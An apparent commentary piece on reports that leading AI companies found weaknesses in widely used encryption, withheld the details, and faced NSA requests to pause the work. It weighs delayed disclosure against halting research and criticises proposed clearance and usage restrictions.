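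The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. They have restricted access to the findings and won't publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They are also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

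VandeHei reports that the companies have not broken encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. Nobody outside can confirm this yet.

Withholding the details makes sense because a fix exists but will take time to install. Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish their own move to post-quantum encryption until the first half of 2027. Ordinary companies lose little by not knowing the details, since they need to make the same move whichever older encryption method is weak. But the delay can't protect encrypted messages already recorded by someone who can keep them and decrypt them once the details become known.

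Besides seeking secrecy, the NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The joint statement doesn't mention a pause. VandeHei says it is unclear whether every company complied, but Faisal (2026), in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*, summarizes a Reuters report that all three leading companies did. By that account, Anthropic's work has been on hold since October, and Google's nearly stopped in November.

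Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, argues that researchers should disclose dangerous findings carefully and give defenders time to respond (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She opposes slowing the research, because people trust encryption only after experts have tried hard to break it, and because researchers in other countries can make the same discoveries. She also co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in cryptography.

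She is right to distinguish delaying publication, which gives defenders time to act on a weakness, from stopping the search, which leaves the weakness for someone else to find. The best argument against continuing the search is the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. If they are right, more research would also mean more to steal. The companies can reduce that risk by limiting who sees the findings, but they can't eliminate it.

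The NSA is now considering longer-lasting restrictions. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that these could include security clearances for people doing sensitive cryptography work and limits on commercial users' ability to find weaknesses with AI. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that major companies and independent experts think such controls would harm national security.

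A clearance requirement would probably exclude many of the best academic cryptographers, because the United States generally grants clearances only to its own citizens. Limits on commercial users would also make it harder for outsiders to test the post-quantum methods that everyone is supposed to adopt. If those methods also have a weakness, it would be much better to find it before everyone has switched to them.
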